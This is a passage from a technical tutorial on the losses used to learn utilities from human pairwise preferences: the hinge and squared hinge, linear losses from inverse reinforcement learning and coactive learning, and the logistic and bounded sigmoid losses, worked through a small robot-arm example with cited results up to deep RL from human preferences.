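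The squared norm gives most features at least some weight, which makes a utility with thousands of features hard to interpret. In *Non-convex Regularizations for Feature Selection in Ranking With Sparse SVM*, Laporte, Flamary and colleagues (2015) replace it with penalties that set many weights to exactly zero. One such penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, keeps the problem convex. On nine document-ranking data sets, utilities learned with their non-convex penalties predicted about as well as those learned with this sum, while using as few as one sixth as many features.

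### The squared hinge and large rankings

A common variant squares the penalty:

ℓ(d) = max(0, 1 − d)²

The ordinary hinge has a corner at d = 1, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. The squared hinge has a slope of −2(1 − d), which reaches zero smoothly. This suits Newton-type solvers, which use the curvature of the loss to take larger, better-aimed steps. But squaring penalizes large violations more heavily. On the cup data, the total loss is 17.0 for A and 2.88 for B, and the fifth comparison accounts for 16 of A's 17. Squaring also reduces the loss from small shortfalls, so each of A's correctly ranked comparisons now adds 0.25 instead of 0.5.

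The number of comparisons becomes a problem when they come from a ranking. A person who puts 1,000 trajectories in order implies 499,500 pairs. Airola, Pahikkala and Salakoski (2010), in *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees*, avoid listing them. Their starting point is a formula that Joachims published in 2006. Each pair with d below 1 adds 1 + U(rejected) − U(preferred) to the loss, so it is enough to know how often each trajectory plays either role. Let rᵢ be the number of pairs with d below 1 in which trajectory i is the rejected one, and sᵢ the number in which it is the preferred one. Then the total hinge loss and its gradient are

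Σᵢ [(rᵢ − sᵢ) U(τᵢ) + rᵢ] and Σᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ) ψ(τᵢ)

For example, suppose a person ranks a above b and b above c, while the current weights give them utilities of 2, 1.5 and 1.8. The pairs ab, ac and bc have utility differences of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, so their hinge losses are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3, for a total of 2.6. Counting how often each trajectory is preferred and rejected gives the same total. Trajectory a is preferred twice and contributes −4. Trajectory b is preferred once and rejected once, and contributes 1. Trajectory c is rejected twice and contributes 2 × 1.8 + 2 = 5.6.

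To find the counts, the algorithm sorts the m items by their current utility and goes through the list twice, first in ascending and then in descending order. In the first pass, it adds the person's scores to a balanced search tree. When it reaches item i, the tree holds the scores of all items with a utility below U(τᵢ) + 1, and rᵢ is the number of these scores that are higher than item i's own. In the second pass, a new tree holds the scores of all items with a utility above U(τᵢ) − 1, and sᵢ is the number of these that are lower than item i's. Each node of a tree records how many items lie below it, so each count takes about log m steps, and the time for one evaluation grows roughly as m log m instead of m². An outer loop uses these evaluations to build a piecewise linear approximation of the loss from below, in a number of rounds that does not depend on m.

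Airola and colleagues tested the method on up to 512,000 news documents with about 50,000 features. Training took 18 minutes, compared with 83 hours for SVM-rank, Joachims's own software. A solver for the squared hinge ran out of memory beyond 8,000 documents because it stored every pair, but up to that size its test error was similar to that of the ordinary hinge. This similarity is only weak evidence about how the losses compare on human answers. The scores in the news data were an exact linear function of the features, so no comparison was wrong, and the two losses differ most on wrong answers.

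The saving also requires a ranking or a set of ratings. If a robot asks a person to compare 50 separate pairs, the algorithm has only those 50 comparisons to process and saves nothing. If the person instead ranks several small groups, such as the trajectories from each starting state, the algorithm can process each group separately and add up the results.

### Comparing trajectories and comparing states

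In their survey, Wirth and colleagues list four groups of researchers who used the hinge loss to learn behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag compared whole trajectories. The other three groups compared single states, so their difference vector is φ(s) − φ(s′), where φ(s) describes the preferred state and φ(s′) the rejected one.

Akrour's group called its 2011 method preference-based policy learning. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2013 preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz, presents the method's first step as the ranking SVM problem given above. The method bases its trajectory features on clusters of moments in the robot's run that have similar sensor readings and motor commands. SVM-rank then fits the weights, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly varies the current policy to find a better one. It scores each policy by its estimated utility plus a bonus for exploration.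 The person compares the resulting trajectory with the best one so far, and the cycle repeats.

The clusters come from moments the robot has already experienced, so new trajectories can change the features. A trajectory's utility may then change even if the person's opinion of it does not. This is less of a problem for a method that refits all the weights after each answer than for one that treats the utility as a fixed reward.

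*APRIL* (2012), short for *Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning*, continues this work with the same loss. Wirth and colleagues explain that in Akrour's methods, the policy search explores what the robot can do, while a separate criterion explores the person's preferences by favouring trajectories that would reduce uncertainty about them. This reduces the number of questions, but the policy search has to run for several rounds before each new one. The methods therefore need many robot trials, which makes them better suited to a simulated robot than a real one.

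When preferences compare states, the learner doesn't have to work out which steps earned a preference, but the person has to judge what each state will lead to. Someone comparing two chess positions, for example, has to judge how the game will probably continue from each. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012, 2015) took such judgements from annotated chess games, and Runarsson and Lucas (2012, 2014) learned from state preferences in Othello. Both groups assumed that a preference between states reflects their long-term value under the best play. The program can then choose moves directly from the learned utility, by taking the legal move that leads to the state with the highest expected utility.

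This requires a model of what each action leads to, which the rules of a board game supply but a robot often lacks. The utility also applies only to the task the learner fitted it to. Wirth and colleagues point out that a long-term value is difficult to transfer to another task because it depends on the best policy. A reward for single steps transfers more easily. Both groups worked from a fixed initial set of preferences and chose no new questions during learning.

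In *An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion*, Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues (2010) used learned costs to guide LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, over uneven ground. The robot plans its route, replans it in real time, and uses reflexes and feedback control to handle disturbances. The planner needs a cost for each place and posture, and they report that learning these costs saved them much of the careful engineering otherwise required.

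According to the survey, the preferences in this project concerned the immediate quality of a state. Knowing that a firm foothold is better than a loose one does not settle whether one loose foothold is worse than a detour over five firm ones. Zucker and colleagues address this by treating the learned utility as an approximate reward and adding it up along the route. However, the ranking SVM fixes only the differences in utility between states. Adding a constant to every state's utility would not change which comparisons are satisfied, but it could make a long route look better or worse than a short one. The designer therefore has to choose that constant by other means. According to the survey, the person could also guide the learning by picking any state the planner had visited and adding a preference about it.

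### What a wrong answer can do

The hinge penalty grows without limit as d falls, so a single comparison can reverse the sign of a weight, as it does in the cup data set. With only the first four comparisons and C = 1, the best weights are (0.64, 0.34), which reward both progress and a level cup. With the full data set, which adds the fifth comparison, the best weights are (−0.37, 0.59), which reward the arm for moving away from the shelf. The objective, including the norm term, is 1.55 for these weights, compared with 2.9 for B and 6.5 for A.

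The new weights violate only the fourth comparison, so they have the same 0/1 loss as A. The hinge loss breaks this tie in favour of the fifth answer because its difference vector is so long. For small C, the weights are proportional to the sum of the five difference vectors, whose progress components add up to −1. A larger C lets some comparisons reach the margin, but the weight on progress stays negative for every positive C. This is sensible if the person really wanted the arm to move back, but if they pressed the wrong button, one mistake has outweighed four correct answers about progress, and no choice of C fixes this.

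*Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) still uses the hinge loss as the baseline for its 0/1-based loss, but for ordinary classification rather than preference learning.

The loss is zero whenever d is at least 1. This prevents easy comparisons from dominating the fit, but it also means that two weight vectors of equal length that reach 1 on every comparison have the same objective value, even if one separates most pairs much more widely.

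The hinge loss also gives no probability for an answer. If it were a negative log-likelihood, an answer would have probability exp(−max(0, 1 − d)) and the reverse answer would have probability exp(−max(0, 1 + d)). These should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.74 at d = 0 and 1.14 at d = 1. A learner could still rank trajectories with the fitted weights, but it could not predict that the person will choose one of them 80% of the time, or update a posterior without further assumptions. This seriously limits a robot that has to decide what to ask next. Akrour's group moved to an explicit noise model in its 2013 and 2014 papers, which use the integrated piecewise likelihood.

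## Linear penalties from inverse reinforcement learning and coactive learning

The hinge loss ignores a comparison once its utility difference reaches 1. Two other losses keep falling as d grows, so even an answer that the weights reproduce easily continues to affect them. The two-slope loss is steeper for violated comparisons:

ℓ(d) = −d if d > 0, and −2d if d ≤ 0

The plain linear loss is −d for every value of d. Both losses are negative for satisfied comparisons, so the total that the learner minimizes can fall far below zero.

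| Comparison | Two-slope, A | Two-slope, B | Plain, A | Plain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 each | −2 each | −0.5 each | −2 each |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | −5.2 | 1.0 | −5.6 |

Both losses are lower for candidate B than for A, as is the hinge loss. The two-slope loss equals −d + max(0, −d), so its total exceeds that of the plain loss by the total size of the violations, which is 3 for A and 0.4 for B.

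### From an expert's policy to pairs of trajectories

The two-slope loss comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the idea that the expert's policy should earn at least as much reward as any other policy. If the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected total is θ·ψ(π), where ψ(π) is the feature vector that policy π produces on average. Every other policy πᵢ then gives a condition on the weights:

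θ·(ψ(expert) − ψ(πᵢ)) ≥ 0

Setting all the weights to zero meets every condition, because all policies then earn the same. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore look for a reward that separates the expert clearly from the alternatives. The opposite problem can also arise, where the features are too crude for any useful weights to make the expert the best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give this as the reason for replacing the strict conditions with a soft penalty. The learner maximises

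Σᵢ c(θ·(ψ(expert) − ψ(πᵢ))), where c(x) = x if x > 0 and 2x otherwise

with each weight between −1 and 1. Changing the sign of c gives the two-slope loss.

The algorithm generates the alternative policies itself. It starts with a random policy, finds the weights that best separate the expert from it, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for those weights. It then adds that policy to the alternatives and repeats the cycle. The Brown University slides describe the original algorithm as an important first step but not very practical. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) rewrites Ng and Russell's convex formulation for a standard software package and extends it to recorded expert trajectories that may be far from optimal.

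In 2016, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann adapted the penalty to preferences by replacing the two policies with the two trajectories being compared. The function c then takes the utility difference d as its argument.

This makes the features easier to obtain, because a trajectory's features can be computed directly from the recording, while a policy's average features depend on how the environment responds to each action. The person also doesn't need to be an expert at the task. But there is less reason to reward large differences. Ng and Russell could assume that the expert's policy was better than every alternative, while a person who picks the better of two mediocre trajectories may see hardly any difference between them.

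### Solving it as a linear program

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The function c has a corner at zero, but c(d) is always the smaller of d and 2d, so the learner can introduce one extra variable tᵢ per comparison and solve

maximise Σᵢ tᵢ

subject to tᵢ ≤ θ·xᵢ, tᵢ ≤ 2θ·xᵢ and −1 ≤ θⱼ ≤ 1

The solver raises each tᵢ until it meets the lower of its two limits. Under candidate A, for example, the fifth comparison has limits of −3 and −6, so t₅ is −6.

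The best weights for the first four cup comparisons are (1, 1), which satisfy all four. Adding the fifth comparison changes the best weights to (−1, 1), with a total loss of −5.9, so a single answer moves the weight on progress from one end of its range to the other.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann report that a commercial solver needed less than 0.1 seconds for each linear program, including those for a pendulum task with 700 features, and the results were often competitive with a Bayesian fit that took 80 to 150 seconds. On the acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing upwards, they tested only the linear program. After 15 rounds its median score was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for EPMC, an earlier preference-based method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. This shows that the linear program can work on a hard control task, but the improvement can't be attributed to the two-slope loss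 because the two methods differ in much more than the loss.

### Why the weights need a bound

Like the plain loss, the two-slope loss can fall without limit as θ grows. For example, B scores −5.2 and 10B scores −52. Without a bound on θ, the linear program would therefore have no finite optimum whenever some weights have a negative total loss. The hinge loss avoids this because it never falls below zero.

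Some data sets have no such weights. In a cycle of preferences, for example, the values of d add up to zero, so the plain linear loss is zero for any weights. But the two-slope loss is positive unless every d is zero, because it counts violations double.

The size of the bound affects only the length of the best θ, but bounding each weight separately also affects the direction of θ. Let s be the sum of all the difference vectors, which is (−1, 5.6) for the cup data. The plain linear total is then −θ·s, and the learner minimises it by setting each weight to 1 or −1 to match the sign of that component of s. The result is (−1, 1), the same as for the two-slope loss. The data determine only the signs of these weights, so the relative importance they give to each feature depends on the designer's choice of units rather than on the person's preferences.

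The two-slope loss can also give intermediate weights, because the best solution may lie at a corner where some d is zero. Which corner is best depends on the factor 2, which is a choice. If violations counted four times as much as satisfied differences, the cup data would give (−0.07, 1), which makes the fifth comparison a tie. If they counted thirty times as much, the best weights would all be zero, because with any other weights the penalty for violations would exceed the gain from satisfied differences.

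A designer can instead limit the length of the whole weight vector to 1. The plain linear loss then needs no solver. For a fixed length, θ·s is largest when θ points in the same direction as s, so the minimiser is

θ = s/‖s‖

For the cup data, the weight vector is (−0.18, 0.98), with a total loss of −5.69. To find it, the learner only has to add up the difference vectors and rescale the result. Under the same limit, the two-slope loss gives (−0.09, 1.00).

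### How easy answers outvote a violated one

The linear losses keep decreasing as d grows, so a comparison satisfied by a large margin can offset a violated one. A comparison with d = 2 cancels one with d = −2 under the plain loss and one with d = −1 under the two-slope loss.

This can produce mistakes even when the data are separable. The first four cup vectors sum to (2, 5.8), so the plain loss with a length limit gives θ = (0.33, 0.95). These weights violate the fourth comparison (d = −0.03), although A satisfies all four. Turning θ towards A would correct the mistake, but it would also reduce the first three differences, which are already large, and their combined reduction would raise the plain loss by more than the correction would lower it.

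The steeper penalty for violations helps a little. The two-slope loss gives weights of (0.37, 0.93), which make the fourth comparison a tie. If the person repeated the easy first answer, the best weights would violate the fourth comparison again. With the ranking SVM at C = 10, the repeated answer would not change the weights, because its d is already 1 and it adds no loss.

A designer who uses a linear loss should therefore choose carefully which pairs the person compares. Many comparisons between an excellent trajectory and a terrible one will dominate the fit, even though close pairs show the person's finer preferences. The plain loss does have an advantage when answers are unreliable, because reversing each answer at random with the same probability below one half shortens the expected sum without changing its direction.

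### Coactive feedback

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues derive the plain linear loss from a robot-learning method that never writes down a loss. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, built it on coactive learning, in which a person repeatedly improves the machine's proposals. The robot receives a task, samples possible trajectories, and proposes the one with the highest current utility. The person either accepts it or offers a better one, which need not be the best. The robot then updates its weights and moves on to the next round:

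θ ← θ + η(ψ(improved) − ψ(proposed))

Here η is the step size. The gradient of −d with respect to θ is −x, so one gradient step on the plain linear loss adds ηx to θ, which is this update. Jain and colleagues use η = 1. Since they start with all weights at zero, any other constant would change the length of θ but not the ranking of trajectories.

The user can improve a trajectory in several ways. One is to go down the robot's ranked list and click the first trajectory that is better than the top one. Another is to move a badly placed point of the path by hand. This is possible on Baxter, a two-armed robot with a zero-gravity mode that makes its arm almost weightless when somebody holds its wrist. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added an on-screen version of this correction for the PR2, a robot without this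 mode. All of these are easier than demonstrating a whole trajectory, which would require guiding a seven-jointed arm through a consistent series of positions.

The update comes from the preference perceptron in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012). After several rounds, θ is the sum of all the difference vectors, so it points in the same direction as the minimiser of the plain loss under a length limit. The survey's label is correct in this sense, but max(0, −d) fits the updates equally well. When the user picks a trajectory that the robot's current utility ranks lower, d is negative or zero, and for negative d the two losses have the same slope. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) also derives the update from a convex surrogate that is an upper bound on a 0/1 loss. Plain −d cannot be such a bound because it is negative for satisfied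 comparisons.

The difference matters if a designer applies the update to stored answers and the weights already reproduce some of them. Always adding x over the five cup comparisons, in order, gives (−1, 5.6). Adding x only when d is zero or negative skips the second and third comparisons and gives (−2, 1.6), which puts far more weight on moving away from the shelf.

### The regret bound

Jain and colleagues measure learning by average regret, the amount by which the robot's proposals fall short of the best available trajectories under the person's own utility U*:

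(1/T) Σₜ [U*(best) − U*(proposed)]

Here T is the number of rounds. Nobody can observe U*, but a proof can still limit the regret by assuming how helpful the feedback is. The assumption is that, on average, the improved trajectory closes at least a fraction α of the gap:

E[U*(improved)] ≥ U*(proposed) + α[U*(best) − U*(proposed)] − ξₜ

If the proposal has a utility of 2, the best trajectory has 7 and α is 0.2, the improved one must reach an average of 3. The slack ξₜ covers rounds in which the feedback is worse than this. The expected average regret is then at most of the order of

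1/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξₜ

The robot does not need the value of α, which appears only in the proof. Without slack, four times as many rounds halve the bound. Less helpful users slow learning, since reaching the same bound with α = 0.1 takes a hundred times as many rounds as with α = 1. If the feedback keeps falling short by a constant amount, the second term does not go to zero. The guarantee also assumes that U* is linear in the robot's features, and it covers the quality of the proposals, not the accuracy of the weights.

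### Groceries, knives and egg cartons

In 2013, Jain and colleagues tested the method on 16 supermarket checkout tasks. In some, the object's movement mattered most. Others involved fragile items such as eggs, or a knife near a person. An expert rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings only to score the robot's rankings. The table gives the NDCG for the top-ranked trajectory, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback with no earlier training.

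| Method | Object movement | Fragile surroundings | Near people | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planner without preferences | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Coactive updates | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Maximum margin planning learned from the same kind of feedback but treated each improved trajectory as optimal, so it was trained to rank that trajectory above all others by a margin. As users kept making partial improvements, its training examples increasingly contradicted each other. The result is good evidence for treating an improvement as a single comparison, but weaker evidence about the plain linear loss, because the two methods differ in both their assumptions about the feedback and their loss.

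The coactive method also overtook a ranking SVM within five rounds of feedback. That SVM had learned from expert ratings on other tasks and could not adapt to the new one, so this was not a fair comparison of the linear and hinge losses either.

Five users then trained a real Baxter robot on ten tasks. On average, each task took 5.5 minutes, with about three choices from the ranked list and two corrections by hand. Users rated their own trajectories 3.8 out of 5 on average and those trained by the others about 3.6, though two users preferred the others' trajectories. The 2016 paper extended the evaluation to 35 household tasks.

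*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) provides somewhat better evidence about the size of the update. It studies experts who make only small local improvements, and compares the perceptron with passive-aggressive updates, which use the hinge loss to set how far each answer moves the weights. These updates often help in online classification, but here they brought no significant gain over the perceptron.

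## The sigmoid likelihood and the logistic loss

A designer who uses the hinge or a linear loss chooses the penalty directly. The logistic loss follows from an assumption about how people make mistakes: they usually pick the trajectory with the higher utility, but they err more often when the two utilities are close. The probability of the observed answer is then

p = σ(m·d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

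The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at d = 0. The shape factor m sets its steepness. At a utility difference of d = 2, a person picks the better trajectory 88% of the time if m = 1 and practically always if m = 10.

Researchers use the word "sigmoid" for three related functions that behave quite differently.

| Name | Formula | As d falls far below zero |
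|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid likelihood | 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)) | approaches 0 |
| Logistic loss | log(1 + exp(−m·d)) | grows without limit |
| Bounded sigmoid loss | 1 / (1 + exp(m·d)) | approaches 1 |

The logistic loss, which many papers call the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The bounded sigmoid loss is 1 minus the likelihood and levels off on both sides. The logistic loss flattens out for comparisons that the weights satisfy easily, but for violated ones it approaches a straight line with slope −m. Wirth and colleagues write in their survey that sigmoidal losses saturate the effect of high utility differences, which overcomes a limitation of the linear loss. For the logistic loss, this is true only of comparisons that the weights satisfy.

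### From strengths to probabilities

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It gives each item i a positive strength vᵢ, and the probability that a person prefers item 1 to item 2 is

v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

An item of strength 3 therefore wins three out of four comparisons with an item of strength 1. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice rule extends the formula to any number of options. The chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the options' strengths. The rule follows if the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Knox and colleagues describe the rule as a common model of choice in economics and psychology.

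Strengths have to be positive, but a utility can have either sign. Setting vᵢ = exp(m·U(τᵢ)) solves this, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v₁ gives the sigmoid:

exp(m·U₁) / (exp(m·U₁) + exp(m·U₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·(U₁ − U₂)))

The odds of the observed answer are exp(m·d), so adding utility differences multiplies the odds. If someone prefers a to b with odds of 3 to 1, and b to c with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for a over c. A designer can test this prediction by asking the same questions repeatedly. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of 10 to 1, so m is about 0.0058 per point.

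The sigmoid also follows from a model of noisy perception. Suppose the person perceives each utility with an independent random error and picks the trajectory that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail, the probability of the right choice is exactly the sigmoid. Normally distributed errors would give the cumulative normal likelihood instead.

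Under this model, how often a person makes mistakes reveals the size of m·d. If a person answers the same question 100 times and prefers the same trajectory 88 times, m·d is about log(88/12), or 2.0. Someone who never errs would reveal only the sign of d. Knox and colleagues prove that without noise in the answers, comparisons of summed rewards don't always contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, however many comparisons the learner has.

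### The gradient and one update

The slope of the logistic loss is −m(1 − p), so a gradient step with step size η is

θ ← θ + η·m·Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ

Each answer contributes its difference vector m to the gradient of the log-likelihood, scaled by 1 − p, the probability of the opposite answer. The contribution is close to zero when the current weights give the observed answer a probability near 1, and close to m when they give it a probability near 0.

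Suppose the learner starts at candidate A on the cup data, with m = 1 and η = 0.1. The first four answers each have d = 0.5 and a probability of 0.622, so each pulls with a strength of 0.378. The fifth has d = −3 and a probability of 0.047, so it pulls with a strength of 0.953. The difference vectors of the first four add up to (2, 5.8), which gives a total pull of

0.378·(2, 5.8) + 0.953·(−3, −0.2) = (−2.10, 2.00)

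A tenth of this takes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.79, 0.20), and the total loss falls from 4.94 to 4.14.

If the learner continues, it reaches (−0.77, 1.98) with a loss of 1.38. These weights violate only the fourth comparison and reward the arm for moving away from the shelf. The ranking SVM and the linear losses also end up there, because they all penalise the fifth answer more heavily the further the weights are from reproducing it.

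The logistic loss is convex, since its second derivative, m²p(1 − p), is always positive. Minimising it is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, so a designer can use standard software. But if the program always puts the preferred trajectory first, every example belongs to the same class, and many packages return an error. Swapping the order of some pairs and reversing their labels avoids the error without changing the loss.

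The logistic loss also extends easily to ties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) counts an answer of "equally good" as half a preference in each direction. The loss for a tie is then lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693, and rises on both sides, so minimizing it brings the two utilities closer together.

### Why the bounded loss changes its favourite

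The logistic and bounded losses can disagree about the two candidates.

| Loss | A, m = 1 | B, m = 1 | A, m = 10 | B, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.94 | 1.98 | 30.03 | 4.25 |
| Bounded sigmoid | 2.46 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.76 |

The logistic loss is lower for B at both values of m. The bounded loss is lower for B at m = 1 but for A at m = 10, and the order switches at about m = 4.3.

At m = 1, the curve is so gentle that a correct answer with a small margin still has a large loss. A's first four comparisons, with d = 0.5, have a loss of 0.378 each, for a total of 1.51, and the fifth adds 0.95. B's first three, with d = 2, have a loss of only 0.12 each. Its two violations are so small that they have a loss of 0.55 each, hardly more than a tie.

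At m = 10, the curve is nearly a step function. A difference of 0.5 has a loss of 0.007, and a difference of −0.2 has a loss of 0.88. The fifth comparison adds at most 1 to A's total, however large the violation. The totals are therefore close to the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. For very small m, the bounded loss is nearly a straight line over the range of the data, so it ranks the candidates in the same order as the plain linear loss. Increasing m therefore moves the loss from adding up utility differences toward counting mistakes.

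The logistic loss is also nearly linear in d when m is small, but for large m it approaches m·max(0, −d), which still grows with the size of a violation. Its totals divided by m approach 3 for A and 0.4 for B, so raising m never puts A ahead of B.

The total bounded loss is the expected number of wrong predictions somebody would make by drawing the person's answers at random from the sigmoid model. However, this loss is not convex. At m = 10, the weights (0.98, 0.17) have a loss of 1.01 and (−0.5, 0.87) have 0.99, but (0, 0.63), which lies on the straight line between them, has 1.56. A learner that starts on one side of this ridge can get stuck there.

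The slope of the bounded loss, −m·p(1 − p), is steepest at d = 0 and approaches zero as d moves away in either direction. For the fifth comparison with m = 1, its magnitude is 0.045, compared with 0.953 under the logistic loss. With m = 10, it is practically zero. This limits the effect of accidental answers on the weights, but when the initial weights are poor, the answers that could correct them may also have little effect.

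### The shape factor and the length of θ

The sigmoid contains m and θ only as a product, since m·d = (m·θ)·x, so doubling m has the same effect on every probability as doubling θ. If the best weights for the cup data are (−0.77, 1.98) at m = 1, they are half as long, (−0.39, 0.99), at m = 2. We therefore cannot distinguish a consistent person with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences, however many answers we collect.

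A learner therefore needs to estimate only one of the two. Along B's direction, the best length at m = 1 is about 1.6, with a loss of 1.85. Along A's direction, the best length is zero. A reproduces four of the five answers, but it gives the fifth such a low probability that its total loss is 4.94, higher than the 5 × 0.693 = 3.47 from assigning probability 1/2 to every answer.

The equivalence no longer holds once the total loss contains another term. With a penalty of λ‖θ‖², a larger m lets the learner reach the same probabilities with shorter weights, so multiplying m by 10 has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing λ by 100. Designers who tune both m and λ are therefore tuning a single quantity, λ/m². Knox and colleagues note that, with any additional loss term, rescaling the reward might disturb that term, while changing the temperature, 1/m, affects only the randomness of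 the answers.

Fixing the length of θ without adjusting m sets a minimum on how often the model expects the person to choose the trajectory they like less. The first cup difference vector has length 2.06, so if θ has length 1, its d can't exceed 2.06. With m = 1, the model then assumes that the person chooses wrongly between these two trajectories at least 11% of the time, however strong their preference. Measuring the features in smaller units would lower this figure without any change in the person.

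### What happens on separable data

Without a norm term or a bound, gradient descent lengthens θ forever on separable data. On the first four cup comparisons, for example, the logistic loss is 1.90 for A but only 0.03 for 10A. The direction of θ does settle down, however. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps the weights are

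θ(t) = θ* · log t + a much smaller remainder

where θ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every comparison a d of at least 1. This is the maximum-margin solution that the ranking SVM finds when slack is expensive. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards it although the objective contains neither a margin nor a norm. The starting point doesn't matter, and neither does the step size, as long as it is small enough. The theorem covers classifiers without an intercept, so it applies directly to comparisons.

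The proof uses the fact that a comparison's pull shrinks exponentially as d grows. When θ is long, 1 − p is very close to exp(−m·d), so with m = 1, a comparison with d = 10 pulls about 148 times as hard as one with d = 15. The comparisons with the smallest d soon supply almost the whole gradient, and θ becomes a sum of positive multiples of their difference vectors. The SVM solution has the same form, in which only the support vectors have nonzero weight.

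The weights approach the limiting direction extremely slowly. For the first four cup comparisons, the maximum-margin direction is that of candidate A. Starting from zero with m = 1 and a step size of 0.5, gradient descent satisfies all four comparisons after two steps. After 1,000 steps, the total loss has fallen to 0.008, but the weights are about (10.4, 1.6), still 8.5 degrees from A. After a million steps, the angle is 3.6 degrees. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss usually falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance from the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t.

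A designer who wants the largest margin should therefore use an SVM solver rather than wait for gradient descent to converge. Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty on the norm to the loss. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result that, as this penalty goes to zero, the minimiser approaches the largest-margin direction.

The growing length makes the probabilities misleading. After 1,000 steps on the four cup comparisons, the fourth answer has a probability of 99.3%, although the learner has seen only one answer of that kind. Soudry and colleagues point out that if the maximum-margin weights get even one held-out example wrong, the held-out loss eventually rises with log t, even if the number of mistakes is falling. They trained a neural network on images and saw the validation loss rise from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

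They advise monitoring the error rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. This makes sense if the utility only has to rank trajectories. But if a robot uses the probabilities to decide what to ask next, they need to be realistic, and a rising held-out loss is a good reason to stop early or penalise the norm.

The limit depends on both the loss and the algorithm. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, find that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of d, but not for losses with heavier tails. For the exponential loss, exp(−d), they prove a much faster rate if the step size grows as the gradient shrinks. Soudry and colleagues show an example in which Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, satisfies all the training data but converges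 to a different direction. Many deep-learning packages are set up for Adam, and a linear utility trained with it may not have the maximum margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents the theorem as a standard example of how the algorithm determines which solution is reached when the loss cannot distinguish between them.

### From search results to Atari games

Chris Burges and colleagues published RankNet in 2005. Like Joachims's 2002 ranking SVM, it learned to order search results from pairs, but it used the logistic loss and replaced the linear utility with a neural network. Gradient training requires only a differentiable utility, so the logistic loss works for both linear and neural utilities.

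Christiano and colleagues applied this combination to reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A neural network assigned a reward to each step, and the sum of these rewards was the clip's utility. Unlike in most earlier work, the clips generally started from different states, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers per task nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. In one game, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. In another, it beat an agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to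 collect.

The researchers changed the likelihood in one important way. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers completely at random, so the probability becomes

p = 0.9·σ(d) + 0.05

The change was meant to account for people pressing the wrong button at a constant rate, even when the better clip is obvious. The plain sigmoid implies that such mistakes almost disappear when the difference in utility is large. With the change, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss on a single answer is at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

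On the cup data, this cap can change whether A or B has the lower loss. With d multiplied by a shape factor of m = 10, the plain logistic loss is 30.03 for A and 4.25 for B, but the modified loss is 3.23 for A and 3.85 for B. At m = 1, the modified loss is still lower for B, at 2.09 against 4.35 for A. The cap also makes the loss non-convex, because a decreasing convex loss can't level off as d falls. That hardly matters for a neural network, whose loss isn't convex anyway, but with a linear utility it removes the guarantee of finding the best weights.

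Christiano and colleagues report that the assumption helped in early experiments. Their published tests removed other parts of the method, such as the norm penalty and the choice of questions, but not this assumption, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the results. They also compared the logistic loss with a squared-error fit to the true total rewards. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much, but neither method was consistently better on Atari.

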